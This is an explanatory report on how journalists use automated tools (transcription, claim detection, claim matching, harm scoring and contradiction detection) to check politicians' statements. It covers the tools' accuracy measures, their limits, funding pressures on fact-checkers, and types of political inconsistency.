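# How journalists use automated tools to check politicians' statements: methods, effects and risks

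## What automated political fact-checking is and who uses it

In political fact-checking, a journalist compares a politician's public statement with the evidence and publishes the result. Automated fact-checking uses software for one or more steps of this work, from finding a claim to proposing a verdict. Some systems attempt verdicts, but the software newsrooms use daily mostly transcribes speeches, picks out checkable claims and searches for earlier articles about them. Cuartielles (2026), in *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe*, notes that scholars increasingly use the term "assisted" fact-checking because verification still needs human oversight.

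The practice is a little over ten years old. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tried automated methods in 2013 and began building its own AI tools in 2016. ClaimBuster, a University of Texas program that spots checkable sentences, was first used at the 2016 US presidential debates. The Spanish organisation Newtral followed in 2018 with tools that transcribe and monitor political speeches.

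### Three questions a tool can help with

Suppose a member of parliament says in a debate that burglaries in her city have doubled and that she wants more money for the police. A journalist can check crime statistics to see whether burglaries did double. The journalist can also look up what she said about police budgets in earlier years, and her voting record, which may show that she opposed the last increase.

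Fact-checkers can ask whether a politician's claim is true, whether it conflicts with what the politician said before, and whether it conflicts with what the politician did. The last two questions test for inconsistency, which is a conflict between two statements, or between a statement and an action, of the same politician or party. An inconsistent politician has not necessarily said anything false. She may have changed her mind about police budgets because circumstances changed, or voted against an increase because the same bill closed a hospital. A politician can also repeat one false figure for ten years without contradicting herself. Inconsistencies range from logical contradictions to looser clashes of values, and both are reasons to ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

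Most of the newsroom tools that researchers have described check whether statements are true. Claim-matching software, for example, compares a new statement with published fact-checks to see whether it repeats a claim already checked, but it does not check whether the speaker has changed position. Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) describes an internal tool at the Guardian that summarises speeches and compares the stances of different members of Parliament. This is closer to checking for inconsistency, but a tool for that purpose has to compare a member's statements with her own earlier ones, a task for which researchers have built a benchmark.

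### The sequence of work

The full fact-checking process has seven steps: collect what politicians say, select the claims worth checking, compare them with earlier statements and fact-checks, verify them against evidence, ask the politician about them, publish, and follow up.

Software contributes most in the first three stages of fact-checking. Newtral's Editor processes recorded and printed speeches, ClaimHunter finds factual claims that politicians post on X, and ClaimCheck looks for repeats of claims already checked. Journalists then judge each claim's check-worthiness, or how much it deserves their time given its importance, doubtfulness or possible harm. Newtral and VerificaRTVE, the checking desk of Spain's public broadcaster, told Cuartielles that they use AI only for gathering and monitoring.

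The role of automation in verification is disputed. Full Fact has built an algorithm that links a claim to official statistics, but David Corney, a data scientist there, told Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche (2024) that most claims need a human explanation even when the software can indicate whether they are true or false. Their paper, *Fact-checking automation*, is an ethnography of Full Fact and the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University in the United States. Journalists at the Greek organisation Check4Facts reverse the usual order by finishing a check by hand and then running a machine-learning tool over it, which sometimes finds sources they had missed.

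Journalists still do the asking and publishing themselves. They decide whether to send a politician a clarification question about a doubtful claim or apparent contradiction, and whether the reply changes the story. After publication, Newtral, Maldita.es, EFE Verifica and AFP Fact Check use WhatsApp chatbots to match readers' queries to published checks. Tools can also alert a newsroom when a debunked claim resurfaces, and a person then writes a correction request to the politician or outlet. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* credits this combination with a series of corrections to the claim that Britain has the world's 12th largest "female health gap", including by the House of Commons Library, the Scottish government and several MPs.

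Squash, an experimental system from the Duke Reporters' Lab, shows why journalists still handle the later steps themselves. The Lab wanted to put fact-checks on viewers' screens seconds after a politician spoke in a live debate. Squash sent the audio to Google's speech-to-text service, passed the transcript to ClaimBuster, and searched a database of old fact-checks for a match, which a journalist could filter before it went on screen. Larraz and colleagues report that transcripts contained errors and that the search matched words or numbers that were not the point of the sentence. Many claims had no earlier fact-check to match, and an old verdict did not always fit a slightly different claim or a later date. Even with better matching, viewers may take a blank screen for approval if the system corrects some false claims but not others. The team addressed bad matches with Gardener, an intermediate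 tool that offers a reporter three candidate matches to choose from, which makes the process somewhat slower.

### How to read a tool's score

A flag is a tool's alert that a statement may be false, repeated or inconsistent. Imagine a tool that reads 10,000 sentences from a week of debates and raises 100 flags, of which a journalist finds 60 to be right. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 60%. Now suppose those 10,000 sentences contained 80 real cases. The tool caught 60 of them, so its recall, the share of the real cases that it flags, is 75%. The F1 score folds both into one number between 0 and 1:

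F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A tool that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.8% and an F1 of about 0.02. Precision is easier to measure than recall because journalists look at the flagged sentences anyway, whereas measuring recall requires someone to read the sentences the tool didn't flag.

The base rate is the share of items examined that are real cases, here 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%. In a quieter week, there might be only 8 real cases in 10,000 sentences. If the tool's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 6 of the 8 and still raise about 40 false flags, so its precision would fall from 60% to 13%.

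Accuracy, the share of all sentences that a tool sorts correctly, does not show this. The tool in the first week is 99.4% accurate, but a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.2% accurate. Corney made the related complaint to Larraz and colleagues that the 90% accuracy reported for academic models often measures something other than what fact-checkers are looking for, and that a model built for campaign speeches does not transfer to random Facebook pages. The outside models that Full Fact tried were less accurate than advertised, which is one reason the charity built its own.

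### Who uses the tools

AI of some kind is now common among specialist fact-checkers. The Poynter Institute's International Fact-Checking Network, which accredits fact-checking organisations, surveyed its members in February 2026 and received responses from 141 organisations in 71 countries, about three quarters of its membership. The network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) found that 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work and another 27.7% had tested some without adopting them. Only 5.1% did not use AI at all, down from 20% a year earlier.

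These figures are of little use for measuring automated fact-checking in the strict sense, because the survey had no separate category for claim detection (picking out checkable sentences) or claim matching. An organisation that translates articles with a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, counts as a user just as Newtral does. The most common use was research and information gathering (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%), producing images, video or audio (37.2%) and writing or editing (30.7%). Asked about the next three years, 73% of respondents expected AI to play a supporting role, and the share expecting it to take the lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%.

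Cuartielles interviewed 20 people from 19 organisations in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece between May and July 2024. All 19 organisations used AI or had used it, most of all for gathering, monitoring and detection, and least for distribution. That first category includes reverse image search and detectors of AI-generated pictures, so much of it has little to do with politicians' statements. Seven organisations (36.8%) had their own tools. Elsewhere, use could be informal, as at Les Surligneurs in France and Ellinika Hoaxes in Greece, where individual journalists experimented by trial and error. Newtral estimated that AI cut the time it spent detecting factual claims by about 72%. All the organisations wanted human fact-checkers to keep full control, and several had found invented facts in language models' output. The models they named, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, are now several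 generations old, so the interviews are more useful for understanding how newsrooms divide the work than for learning what current models get wrong.

When Larraz and colleagues did their fieldwork, they counted only five organisations that used automation to monitor political speech continuously: Full Fact, Chequeado in Argentina, Africa Check, Newtral and the Duke Reporters' Lab. The study is based on observation and five interviews, held between October 2022 and April 2023, so it provides better evidence about motives and obstacles than about results. The obstacles included cost and a shortage of technical staff. Kate Wilkinson, Full Fact's product manager, added that journalists on a daily deadline resist tools that slow them down while they learn to use them. Hard measurements were scarce. Full Fact reported that before 2019 it detected around 100 checkable claims a day and that its tools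 now let it review around 100,000. These figures measure how many claims are processed, and the number of checks journalists can finish does not rise with them.

Journalists in general use AI often, but seldom to check facts. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* reports a survey of a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists, conducted between August and November 2024.

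| Task | UK journalists using AI for it at least monthly |
|---|---|
| Transcription or captioning | 49% |
| Translation | 33% |
| Grammar checking or copy-editing | 30% |
| Story research | 22% |
| Fact-checking, verification or source assessment | 12% |

Over half of the journalists (56%) used AI for some professional task every week. The 12% figure for fact-checking overstates its use for checking political claims, because the category also includes evaluating sources and covers all subjects. The authors suggest that errors in AI output matter less in transcription than in tasks more central to reporting. A Thomson Reuters Foundation survey in the last quarter of 2024 found higher use. Over 80% of its more than 200 respondents, journalists in over 70 countries, used AI tools. However, they were all former trainees of the foundation, so they do not represent journalists in general.

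### Money and numbers in 2026

Fact-checking organisations, the most likely users of these tools, are declining slightly in number and are short of money. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened during 2025 and more than thirty stopped. The number in the United States fell from 65 to 61 that year, and The Washington Post let its Fact Checker column lapse after almost two decades. The worldwide total is still well above the roughly 180 projects at the end of 2016.

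In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 45.3% of organisations reported lower revenue in 2025, and 38.3% had cut staff. Only 22.6% called themselves financially sustainable. Most (61.7%) had ten or fewer full-time employees, and nearly half named high cost as an obstacle to using AI.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, accounts for a good part of the strain. It had paid outside fact-checkers to assess posts on its platforms since 2016, but in January 2025 it announced that it would stop doing so in the United States. Poynter (2025) reported that the decision affected ten partner organisations, and XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn* dates the formal end to April. American fact-checkers lost mainly income. PolitiFact's *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership* points out that Meta had always exempted politicians' own speech from the programme, and Larraz and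 colleagues argue that reliance on Meta's money had drawn the field towards online rumours and away from political speech. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's average share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 45.5% to 34.3%, while the share of organisations working mostly on political content rose from 11% to 19%, which is consistent with that argument but does not prove it.

Meta's fact-checking programme continues outside the United States, though perhaps not for long. *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta is testing Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, as a possible replacement in 16 Latin American countries, and that its Oversight Board has urged it to keep professional fact-checking as well. Evidence from the United States suggests that users' notes address different content from professional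 fact-checks. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* found a note on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025.

In October 2025 Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its support, which was worth over £1 million the year before. The charity's total income that year was £2.9 million, and £443,482 of the Google-backed money had gone to its AI software, according to *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026). Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, but kept the AI tools, whose intellectual property it owns. Its head of public affairs said it was probably producing fewer fact-checks than a year earlier.

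Weeks after the announcement, Full Fact was offering those tools to American newsrooms ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. The tools scan news, broadcasts and social media for claims and rank them by likely harm. *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025) describes subsidised licences and short training sessions for news desks without engineers. The article does not report how many newsrooms accepted the offer. There was demand for political fact-checking, and in August 2026 PolitiFact announced its largest partnership with local newsrooms to date (Sanders, 2026, *PolitiFact announces national partner network to cover critical midterm races*).

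Full Fact says more than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use its tools, but that number can fall quickly when a grant runs out. The charity introduced the software to 25 Arabic-speaking organisations, and many of them began monitoring events live for the first time. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* reports that funding then fell short, and that fact-checkers in the region lost access and went back to monitoring by hand.

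## Collecting statements and choosing which to check

Automated fact-checking begins with a searchable record of what politicians say. Some sources are already text, such as news articles, social media posts and Hansard, the official report of debates in the UK Parliament. Speech-recognition software transcribes television, radio, podcasts and online video.

Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes how the charity organises this material. A model trained on 10,000 labelled articles sorts each new article into topics from a fixed list of 17, such as health or education. Other models label each claim by its type and by the person making it. Fact-checkers can then search for, say, every claim by a Labour politician that contains a quantity, an example from Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* (2021). Newtral's ClaimHunter started instead from a list of 400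 politicians, whose Twitter accounts it followed, according to Abels (2022), in *What is the future of automated fact-checking?*

A useful entry in such a record holds the exact words, the speaker, the date, the surrounding sentences and a link to the original. Without the surrounding sentences, a reader may not know what "it" means in "we have cut it by half". The link lets a journalist check the original when the software's version looks doubtful. Nyariki reports that Full Fact's dashboard links to the original clip or post.

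Fact-checkers have far more material to search than a newsroom could read. During the 2024 UK general election campaign, Full Fact's tools analysed 136 million words in 142,909 articles, transcripts and posts, according to the charity's annual report (Full Fact, 2026). In that time, the charity produced about 217 verdicts on new or repeated claims, or roughly one for every 600,000 words.

### Errors in transcripts

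Researchers usually measure transcription with the word error rate. They count the words that the software replaces (S), drops (D) or adds (I), and divide by the number of words in a correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The rate is now very low under good conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of dictation systems, found rates of 0.8% to 2.5% for speech at normal volume. But when people whispered, four systems dropped 26% to 32% of the words. In one system, most of the loss came from a separate component that detects when someone is speaking, and a more lenient setting cut the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%.

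Unscripted speech is harder to transcribe automatically, and accuracy varies greatly between speakers. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), the speech recognition system CrisperWhisper transcribed about five minutes of speech from each of thirteen speakers. Its average error rate was 9.88%, but the rates for individual speakers ranged from 3% to 32%. If politicians differ as much, a newsroom could have a nearly perfect record of one minister and an unreliable record of another, and the average error rate would not show the difference.

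Language and cost also affect transcription accuracy. Whisper, a widely used speech-recognition model from OpenAI, mostly had error rates of 25% to 30% on videos in seven languages before additional training, according to *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026). *Quality of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) compared versions of Whisper on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of recordings of people reading aloud. The large version had an error rate of 5.1% and the small one 11.9%, so a newsroom that uses the small version to save on computing costs may double its errors.

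The word error rate gives every word the same weight, so it is a poor guide to how much an error matters politically. Suppose a minister says "we will not raise fuel duty" in a 1,000-word speech and the software drops the "not". The error rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the promise is reversed. Strange errors are safer because people notice them. Adair (2021), in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform*, recalls a speech in which former Iowa governor Tom Vilsack described a powerful storm that had swept through his state, and Google's speech-to-text service produced "armpit sweat". A missing "not" is harder to spot because the sentence still reads fluently, and it could look like a change of position when software compares it with the minister's other statements. Listening to the recording is the only sure way to catch such an error.

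### Wrong speakers, quotations and fabricated clips

Software also has to work out who is speaking. It usually divides a recording into stretches by voice, a step called diarisation, and then tries to match each voice to a name. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) point out in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* that a misattributed word can attach a commitment to the wrong person, rather than just leaving a gap as a missing word does.

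The researchers tested transcription systems on office meetings and dinner parties, using a single distant microphone. Their score counts a correctly transcribed word as an error if the software credits it to the wrong person, and it requires the software to recognise the same person from one recording to the next. The best system, which was the researchers' own product, had an average error rate of 47%, and the next best had 55%. Roughly 30% of the speech in the meetings overlapped, so these conditions are harsher than a parliamentary chamber where members speak in turn, and closer to a televised debate where candidates interrupt each other. Adair lists speaker identification in debates among the problems his team left unsolved.

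Software can identify the right speaker and still attribute the wrong view to them, for example when a politician quotes an opponent in order to attack them. If a health minister says "the opposition claims that our hospitals are collapsing" and the software keeps only the last four words, the record will wrongly show her making that claim herself. Podcasts and radio programmes add to the problem when they play clips of other people. Full Fact uses generative models, which write text in response to instructions, to work out who is claiming what in an article. Full Fact considers them good at this because the answer is in the text itself. The answer will be missing, however, if the attribution is in an earlier sentence that the model does not receive.

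Fabricated recordings can also produce false leads, even when the transcript is accurate. Full Fact checked a viral video that used AI to make Elon Musk appear to say that over a billion people could die by 2030 because of water shortages. A monitoring tool could transcribe such a clip correctly, add the supposed speaker's name and pass it on for checking. The transcript would not show that the recording was fake, so a journalist has to establish where the footage came from before using the words.

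Fact-checkers now routinely encounter fakes. In its review of 2025, Full Fact (2026) reports that it suspected AI involvement in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. Politicians also make synthetic material. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) describes an independent candidate for the Scottish Parliament who shared two AI-generated videos of himself meeting voters and speaking at rallies. He had labelled them "illustrative" and told Full Fact that the events were not real. In the same campaign, the Scottish National Party (SNP) lightened a billboard in a photograph of its leader, John Swinney, and the resulting distortions led some people to suspect that a real event was fake. Newsrooms can therefore reject genuine material by mistake, as well as accept fakes.

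### Parser, a record that journalists build

Gigafact, an American non-profit, limits some of these errors by controlling what enters its database, Parser. Parser transcribes recordings of politicians and extracts their claims, but Gigafact does not let AI collect material from other websites automatically. Journalists add each recording themselves or pay Gigafact's staff $8 to do it. Subscribers pay $120 a month and can search more than 2,500 hours of speech. A button beside each claim opens the transcript at that point.

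Parser can still make attribution errors. To reduce them, it relabels advertisements, clips of outsiders and passages credited to the wrong speaker. Users can also read the model's reasons for identifying a speaker and overrule it. Gigafact says a recent update made speaker identification 60% more accurate, but without a starting error rate, a newsroom cannot tell from this figure how often the name is wrong.

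The examples on Gigafact's site show what reporters use Parser for. Tom Kertscher of Wisconsin Watch found a congressional candidate's misleading claim that her opponent had lobbied for higher petrol prices. A Texas Tribune reporter used Gigafact's tools to summarise dozens of hours of Senator Ted Cruz's podcast, which has more than 500 episodes. These examples are endorsements on a sales page and don't measure how well the tool works.

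Full Fact's automatic collection is better for discovering unexpected claims and finding how widely a claim has spread. Reporters have more reason to trust that a recording in Parser is genuine and relevant, but its coverage depends on what journalists thought worth adding. A search that finds nothing may only mean that nobody uploaded the interview. Neither kind of record can prove that a politician never said something, because the statement may be missing from it.

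### Finding checkable sentences

Most sentences in a speech are greetings, opinions, promises or attacks, which claim detection filters out. ClaimBuster, an early University of Texas program, scored each sentence in a debate transcript by how likely it was to contain a factual claim worth checking. Journalists could then start with the highest-scoring sentences.

The Duke Reporters' Lab used ClaimBuster to email fact-checkers a daily selection of claims from cable television and Twitter. Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020), written by the Duke lab's directors, reports that journalists used the emails less than the team had hoped. The emails looked the same every day and included many statements by television reporters, in whom political fact-checkers had little interest. In September 2019 the Duke lab hired a student to pick the best claims and write a livelier message.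 The student's first message led PolitiFact to check a claim by Joe Biden's campaign about workplace immigration raids, which it rated "Half True".

In 2019 Full Fact moved to BERT, a Google language model that the charity trained further on sentences its annotators had labelled. This classifier sorts claims into types, including quantities, cause and effect, and predictions. Full Fact discards predictions because nobody can verify them yet. The classifier's labelling reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands.

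Full Fact's reported figure of 100,000 claims a day probably includes material from outside the UK. Its 2021 slide set *Bad information ruins lives* puts the number of sentences collected daily from UK media at 100,000 and adds that most are not claims.

Generative models now do part of this work. According to the newsletter News Machines, Full Fact launched a two-stage system in May 2025. It first uses keywords to pick out subjects such as energy or asylum, and a model then ranks the claims by check-worthiness. A claim scores higher if it affects many people and is specific and measurable, and lower if it is a prediction or a personal experience that outsiders cannot verify.

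Recent tests on political text show how much a model's performance depends on training. The tests use PoliClaim, a set of single sentences from political speeches and debates that annotators have marked as checkable or not. *RAVE* (Li and Zubiaga, 2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to classify the sentences. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) first trained several models, including RoBERTa, on PoliClaim examples. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, is older and much smaller than GPT-4o.

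| Method on PoliClaim | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o with web search results and source ratings | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa after training | – | – | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa after training, with Wikipedia summaries | – | – | 0.90 |

About 64% of the test sentences are checkable, so a program that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of 0.78. GPT-4o scored lower because it missed half of the checkable sentences, although nearly everything it flagged was correct. A small newsroom with time for three checks a day might accept missing that many, but one trying to record every factual claim by a candidate could not. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the result does not show what current ones would miss. But a far smaller model did better than GPT-4o after training on labelled political sentences, which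 shows that general ability is no substitute for training examples.

Wikipedia summaries, added as background information, raised RoBERTa's score by only 0.3 points out of 100 and lowered the score of another trained model, Mistral, by almost three.

Vague language explains many of the misses. One speaker in the collection said that the state had found a way to make significant progress on its neglected roads and bridges. A journalist could test that against spending and inspection records, but GPT-4o classified it as rhetoric because it contained no date, number or name. Li and Zubiaga found that 30% of PoliClaim's checkable sentences name no person, place, organisation or event, compared with 5% in a collection of tweets about COVID-19. The share is 81% among the uncheckable political sentences. A lack of names is therefore an unreliable sign that a sentence cannot be checked. Splitting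 speeches into single sentences makes it less reliable still, because the name is often in the sentence before. As a result, a politician who boasts in general terms is less likely to appear on the list than one who gives a figure.

### Ranking claims by importance and harm

Some checkable statements may not be worth a journalist's time. Full Fact (2025) says it would usually check a false claim by the Prime Minister on national radio before one by a councillor on local radio. It also favours claims that people repeat. For example, its staff have on more than 50 occasions seen politicians and the media confuse the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases. Staff also ask whether their checks cover the whole political spectrum.

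Fact-checkers also consider a claim's potential harm, and Full Fact has partly automated this assessment. Nyariki reports that the software scores each claim on how wrong it is, how believable it is and how likely people are to act on it. The scoring uses a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of Africa Check, who examined 250 inaccurate or misleading claims to find out why some led to harm and similar ones did not. In *Fact-checking what matters*, Cunliffe-Jones (2026) counts as harm only consequences that others can verify, such as injury, unrest, economic damage or distorted public policy, so a false belief is not enough by itself.

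If a politician falsely says a city's tap water is poisonous, a fact-checker using the model first asks whether believing the claim would leave people with a substantially false understanding. This claim would, but a true warning that named the wrong reservoir might not. The fact-checker then estimates whether enough people believe the claim to cause a particular harm. The number needed varies greatly with the harm. A single believer attacked the Washington restaurant at the centre of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, but changing an election result takes thousands. Public reactions are the best evidence of belief. Where there are none, the fact-checker considers the claim's plausibility, simplicity, repetition and emotional force, and the apparent credibility of its source. Finally, the fact-checker considers whether believers have the means and motivation to act, now or after hearing the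 claim many times.

The first judgment in Cunliffe-Jones's procedure, how wrong a claim is, is hard to automate because it relies on evidence gathered during the fact-check. A tool that ranks claims before anyone has checked them can only estimate how wrong they are. Full Fact says it never uses a model to judge whether a claim is true, because no model can do so reliably. The tool's score can help fact-checkers decide which claims to check first, but a high score is not evidence that a politician said something false.

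Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studied the 2024 trial found that the model helped fact-checkers focus limited resources on urgent claims. Cunliffe-Jones says it is hard to keep judgments consistent between people and organisations. He wants independent researchers to test whether the model predicts harm by comparing its forecasts with what later happened.

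### Recognising a repeated claim

Before researching a claim, a journalist can use claim-matching software to search for a matching claim that a colleague has already checked. Full Fact's *Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021) defines two claims as matching if they have the same truth conditions, meaning that no possible situation would make one true and the other false.

No program can calculate truth conditions directly, so the software approximates them in steps. It first uses a language model to turn each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Sentences with similar meanings should have arrows that point in nearly the same direction, even if they share few words.

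The software then retrieves the closest pairs. *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims* (Corney, 2022) lists three signals that Full Fact used: the similarity of the vectors, a conventional keyword score, and a comparison of the people, places and organisations named. The last is needed because matching by vectors alone often mixed up different people or places. "Boris Johnson stated that inflation fell to 2%" is very close in meaning to the same sentence about Emmanuel Macron, but one can be true while the other is false.

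Next, a model combines these signals and estimates the probability that the two sentences make the same claim. More than 4,000 volunteers helped Full Fact to train it by labelling 250,000 pairs. Full Fact's *How thousands of helpers are training up our fact checking AI* (2022) describes a match that the older version of the tool missed and the retrained one found. The charity had checked a claim that turning cars must give way to cyclists on both sides of them, and a newspaper later told motorists that cyclists could pass them on the left as well as the right in a traffic jam. The example also shows a weakness. Priority at a turn and permission to pass in a jam are different rules, so the fact-check was relevant to the newspaper's sentence but its verdict did not automatically apply.

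Full Fact has since added a generative model, which needs fewer examples and is easier to adapt to new languages. Vykopal, Hyben and Moro (2025) found in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* that language models could remove many of the irrelevant fact-checks that a search retrieved for social media posts.

Finally, someone has to check whether the facts have changed. When Full Fact wrote its definition in 2021, "inflation is 2.5%" had been true in the UK for five months of the previous ten years, so an old verdict on that sentence doesn't show whether it is true today. Precision also matters, because a fact-check confirming that inflation is exactly 2.9% means a politician who says "about 3%" is also right, but if the fact-check finds the exact figure false, the looser claim may still be true.

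Full Fact's figures show that genuine matches are rare. In 2021 it compared 40 to 80 recent fact-checks with up to 100,000 sentences a day, which makes 4 to 8 million possible pairs. According to its slides from that year, it found 0 to 10 matches a day. The charity now processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. News Machines reported in 2025 that 10 million daily comparisons produce only dozens of genuine matches. That is plausible given the growth in volume, but Full Fact's own published figures are from 2021.

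When only about 10 in every 100,000 sentences are real matches, a matcher that wrongly flagged one sentence in a thousand would raise about 100 false flags for every 10 real ones. For this reason, Full Fact's staff review the likely matches before they contact anyone.

Other newsrooms have built claim matchers specifically for politicians. *A starter pack of claim matching for fact-checking in five steps*, by McKeon, Larraz and colleagues, describes how Newtral and the Australian broadcaster ABC designed ClaimCheck. Their prototype monitored tweets by all sitting politicians in Spain and Australia. The main problem the newsrooms set out to solve was that politicians rephrase a false claim when they repeat it.

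### Why Squash struggled

Duke's Squash system showed old fact-checks on screen during live speeches, when matching them to statements is hardest. Some of its failures were technical. In its first test, it matched Donald Trump's remark about men walking on the moon with a Washington Post fact-check about road permits, because both contained the word "years". Current language models are much less likely to make that mistake.

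The larger problem was a lack of published fact-checks, which better models would not have solved. During a news conference by President Biden, Squash found two matches in more than an hour. Trump's speeches could produce several dozen possible matches, while those of Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic nomination, could produce none. Adair's colleagues estimated that the system needed dozens of fact-checks on a single candidate, across many topics, to work well. The shortage made it unusable at state and local events.

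The timing also confused viewers. Each fact-check stayed on screen for 15 seconds so that viewers could read it, and by then the candidates might have made two more claims. When two candidates argued, viewers could not always tell whose statement "False" referred to.

Full Fact's live tool avoids these display problems because it sends its transcripts and alerts to fact-checkers rather than the audience. News Machines reports that local journalists used it to follow a five-hour presidential debate in Liberia. A mistaken alert wastes some of a journalist's time, whereas a mistake on Squash's screen could have misled viewers about a candidate.

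### What the monitoring misses

Software cannot routinely search private messages, such as those in WhatsApp groups, so fact-checkers rely on people to forward what they receive. A project by Meedan, a technology non-profit, matched such tips with Indian fact-checks in five languages and could automatically reply with the relevant article. Fact-checkers can learn from these tips what some recipients found suspicious, but not how many others saw the message.

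Short videos are public but hard to monitor, because claims can spread across several platforms before anyone transcribes them. Full Fact and Maldita.es' *Prebunking at Scale* (2025) describes a joint project with a European network of fact-checkers to detect emerging false stories in these videos. The first version supports five languages. News Machines reported a goal of 20 by the end of 2025, but in its review of that year, Full Fact moved the target to more than 20 languages by the end of 2026.

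Speakers of smaller languages get less from the tools at every step, since transcription, claim detection and matching all need examples to learn from. Even for Portuguese, a widely spoken language, the Brazilian organisation Aos Fatos was developing its own transcription program in 2022. Full Fact's main tools work in three languages. According to the charity's review, 29 organisations in 14 countries used the tools during 2025, well below the total Full Fact usually cites.

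Local politicians often go unchecked, even in English. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* reviewed more than 970 fact-checks from the 2022 American election campaign and found that the vast majority of state and local politicians were never the subject of one. Claim matching reinforces this gap because politicians who have never been checked have no earlier verdicts to match with their new statements.

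Before the elections of May 2026, when thousands of candidates stood for the Scottish and Welsh parliaments and for councils in much of England, Full Fact used its AI tools to monitor claims that candidates posted on social media. Democracy Club, a group that compiles information about candidates, had listed many of their accounts. The monitoring found an incorrect statistic about youth unemployment from a Plaid Cymru candidate for the Welsh parliament, which the party deleted after Full Fact's fact-check. Full Fact has not reported how many accounts it followed or how many flags were useful, so the case shows that the method can find an obscure claim but not how many it missed.

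Readers sent other leads through a tip line, including local claims by Reform UK about council tax. Full Fact's biggest investigation of the campaign looked at printed leaflets with misleading bar charts and other claims about voting intentions. It found more than a dozen of these leaflets, which monitoring candidates' posts and broadcasts might not have uncovered.

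## Detecting contradictions between a politician's statements

To detect a change in a politician's position, software has to find two conflicting sentences on the same subject. Claim matching, which finds sentences that mean the same thing, uses methods that are poorly suited to this. "We will raise fuel duty" and "we will not raise fuel duty" share almost every word and have similar vectors, so a matcher could mistakenly label the second a repeat of the first.

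Automated contradiction detection usually starts with natural language inference, a task in which a program classifies two texts as agreeing, contradicting each other or being unrelated. For example, "the minister spent all of Monday in Leeds" agrees with "the minister was in England on Monday", contradicts "the minister flew to Paris on Monday morning" and is unrelated to "the minister opposes fracking".

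Politicians rarely contradict themselves plainly. Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025), in *Misleading through Inconsistency*, give the example of someone who says that the family is the foundation of society and deserves special protection, and that parents should pay for their children's daycare. Both statements can be true, and they seem unrelated at first, but a voter who liked the first might expect the speaker to support free daycare. The researchers wanted software to detect such pairs too, so they defined inconsistency more broadly than contradiction and divided it into three types.

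### Three types of inconsistency

A surface contradiction is visible in the wording alone, and by definition the two statements cannot both be true. One example from the research is "We support the yellow party" and "We never want to collaborate with the yellow party", which seem to conflict whoever is speaking and whether or not the party exists. The example does not strictly meet the definition, however, since a group could support a party's policies and still refuse to govern with it.

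A reader needs some knowledge of the world to see a factual inconsistency. For example, a party might promise both extensive social benefits and lower taxes. The wording of these promises is not contradictory, but generous benefits usually require high taxes, so each promise makes the other harder to believe. In principle, a government could keep both by borrowing the money.

In a value inconsistency, two statements conflict over some value or ideology, even though neither affects whether the other is true. For example, a party might vote for stricter data privacy rules while working on highly targeted advertising, which usually relies on large amounts of personal data.

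In one real case, the AfD, a German far-right party, called for more competition and fewer subsidies in agriculture in a heading of its manifesto. Later, during large farmers' protests, it demanded that the state double the refund farmers receive on diesel. The researchers class the pair as a factual inconsistency because the demand does not mention subsidies, so a reader has to know that such a refund is a form of subsidy. The AfD could reply that returning part of a tax is different from paying a subsidy, or that a general aim of fewer subsidies allows exceptions. A program that receives only the two quotations cannot check whether the text under the manifesto's heading makes such an exception.

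The types of inconsistency differ in how much a journalist has to add. Two quotations and their context may be enough to show a surface contradiction. Showing a factual inconsistency also requires evidence for the fact that connects the statements, such as how the diesel refund works. A value inconsistency depends on how the value is interpreted, and the politician may interpret it differently. The researchers treat conflicts with mere stereotypes, such as a Democrat who dislikes lattes, as unrelated statements rather than inconsistencies.

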